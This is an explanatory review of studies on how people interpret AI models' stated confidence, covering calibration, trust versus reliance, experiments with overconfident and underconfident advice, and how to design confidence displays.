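An honest, well-calibrated confidence report doesn't help a person who misreads or ignores it. Software can convert a stated 95% to 70% and compare the result with a threshold, but a person sees the 95% beside a fluent explanation and may already have an opinion about the answer.

### What readers infer from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini gave to exam and trivia questions, without confidence figures, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with confidence computed from the models' token probabilities.

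The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. People's estimates fell as the wording became less sure, so they understood the words. But longer explanations also raised their estimates, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

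The researchers then simulated a model that hedges when its token probabilities are low, by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match those probabilities. People's estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, but their own final answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

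How much a person gains from a model's confidence reports depends on how well they do the tasks without it. In the earlier example, the model got 70 of 100 tasks right, including 56 of the 68 on which it reported "high" confidence. A person who follows the model on those 68 and does the other 32 alone gets about 75 right in total if they succeed at 60% of the 32, but only about 67 if they succeed at 33%. With reports of this quality, the less knowledgeable person would do better to follow the model on every task and get 70 right.

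### Reported trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers who study displays of a model's confidence measure how much people say they trust the AI, how often they agree with it, and how often their final decision is right. These outcomes do not always change together, as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In their experiment, 410 people judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and could then change their answer. The advice came from earlier participants, and the researchers did not vary its stated confidence.

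When the advice contradicted them, people switched 58% of the time. Those who reported more trust in ChatGPT on the task switched more often, but reported trust accounted for only about a third of the variation (correlation 0.58). Accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was right only 62.5% of the time. Researchers who measured only trust or agreement could have mistaken this for a successful collaboration.

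People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious also reported trusting it more in general, but they were no more willing to take its advice. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they act.

Agreeing with an AI helps when its answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, so agreement needs to be divided further by whether the answer was correct. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, to avoid crediting the AI with answers that people would have given anyway. It reports how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was correct, and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong.

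### Changing the confidence people see

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept an AI's accuracy at 70% but set its average stated confidence at 60%, 70% or 80% for different groups of participants. The 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage.

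| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People lost roughly 40% of the benefit of the AI's advice when its stated confidence was ten points too high or too low. They followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Only about a quarter of the people in the two groups with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although adoption of the advice differed by up to 29 points.

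The experiment had no group that saw advice without a percentage, so it can't show whether a calibrated figure is better than none. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) included such a group in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either the model's own score for the whole answer, its scores for each step of the argument, which the researchers had adjusted to improve calibration, or shading on each word based on token probability. Participants could also follow links and search the web.

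| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People shown the single score seem to have agreed less often with right answers and more often with wrong ones, but these differences were not statistically significant. Shading words significantly raised overall agreement, by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Participants in all four groups reported about the same confidence in the AI.

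The effect of more agreement on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. For questions with two possible answers,

change in accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × change in agreement with them − share that are wrong × change in agreement with them

Because half the AI's answers were wrong, the gain and loss in people's accuracy from word shading nearly cancel (0.5 × 5.9 − 0.5 × 5.6 = 0.15 points). If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points. Researchers often include many wrong answers to measure over-reliance, which makes agreeing with the AI look more harmful than it would be with a more accurate system.

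The city and medical experiments had different results, but they are compatible because they compared different things. Li and colleagues compared a confidence figure that matched the AI's accuracy with figures that did not. Villavicencio and colleagues compared answers that carried the model's raw overall score with the same answers without it. Together, the results suggest that a calibrated figure is better than a miscalibrated one, and that a raw figure may be no better than no figure.

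A model's stated confidence can also make people more or less sure of their own decisions, whether or not its advice is correct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) paired both high and low AI certainty with correct and incorrect advice. Among people who saw no explanation, confidence on a seven-point scale was 0.20 points higher when the AI's certainty was high, and 0.16 points higher when its advice was correct. Across all groups, certainty had a larger effect than correctness, though both effects were small.

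Stated confidence had weaker effects in other experiments. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people's own initial confidence also mattered. In an analysis of only 27 people, each extra point on a five-point confidence scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, even after the researchers controlled for who was right. A stated percentage probably has the most influence when people know little about the question and have little else to judge the answer by, as in the photograph task.

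### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

The much-reported paper *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, none of which varied the model's stated confidence. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

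The press account by Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different sets of data. The "I don't know" figures come from one experiment with 310 people, while the accuracy figures pool several experiments that did not pay participants for accuracy. Only one experiment measured confidence, and in that experiment "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence encouraged people to guess.

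The effect was large in every experiment, and paying for accuracy reduced it only a little. In one version, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Without AI, they got 27% right and declined 41%, losing an average of half a cent per question. With AI available, they got 16% right and declined 8%, losing an average of 6 cents. Paid people did ask for advice less often and answer more accurately than unpaid people with the same access.

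Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the study can't measure how much correct advice would have helped, and its 9% accuracy rate doesn't estimate how people would do with an ordinary assistant. It does show that people can stop saying "I don't know" when an answer is available, even one they have good reason to doubt. A next experiment could add "I am not sure" to some of the wrong answers. The hedging results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this would lower people's confidence in the answers, but people might still not go back to saying "I don't know".

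### Learning how to read the figure

People can learn to adjust for an AI's miscalibrated confidence if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds in which an AI stated its confidence, the person judged whether it was right, and the answer appeared immediately. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one.

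The researchers described this learning with the same kind of curve as Platt scaling. The constant *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w*, which multiplies the log odds of the stated confidence, represents sensitivity to that confidence. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. At these average values, the group would treat a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right at the start and about 32% at the end.

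In the group for whom high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

The task made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence in its right answers barely overlapped with its confidence in its wrong ones (an AUROC above 0.99), a far better separation than for most of the language models discussed earlier. People also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's answer, because the two quantities they were asked to compare were actually identical.

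Li and colleagues got a less encouraging result when people had to make the decision themselves. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, they told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback after each practice task and reported the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters of people given a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those using the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final decisions were not significantly better. Their rating of its predictions fell from 5.22 to 4.42, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They may have overcorrected because a label such as "overconfident" doesn't indicate how much less to trust the AI.

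Without feedback, people may not notice even a consistently wrong adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where people discussed reasoning questions with a language model in five conversations. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. The researchers did not vary stated confidence. In fields where answers go unchecked, people can't learn an assistant's track record from experience, so someone else has to check the answers and show them the results.

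### What to put on the screen

Showing a raw percentage does the most harm when it is consistently too high or consistently too low, users disregard useful knowledge of their own because of it, and they don't see outcomes that would correct their impression. A recalibrated percentage is the better default because users don't have to learn to correct the number themselves, which took people 50 rounds. The evidence for this is indirect, because Li and colleagues set their AI's average confidence to match its accuracy rather than recalibrating a real model's reports.

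A display could also put the model's record at that confidence level beside the figure, for example "of 40 earlier answers given at 95%, 28 were right". This is more specific than an overall success rate and, unlike the label "overconfident", shows how much to adjust the figure. None of these experiments tested such a display. If nobody has checked the model on similar tasks, there is no record or recalibrated figure to show, and the medical study gives little reason to show the raw score instead.

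Words may work as well as numbers for some users, provided the wording is based on the recalibrated figure. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. Adding detail is riskier, because in their own experiment people who saw a score for each step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and also searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

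Designers therefore need to test a confidence display with its intended users. Steinmetz and colleagues give their highest rating for performance testing only to systems whose evaluators have also measured how well users do the task with the AI's help. A test of a confidence display should include a comparison group that sees the same answers without the display, and enough right and wrong answers to measure how much users rely on each. The evaluators should then weight the two results by how often the AI is right in actual use, because a display that stops people from following bad advice can still make their decisions worse overall if it also discourages them from following good advice.
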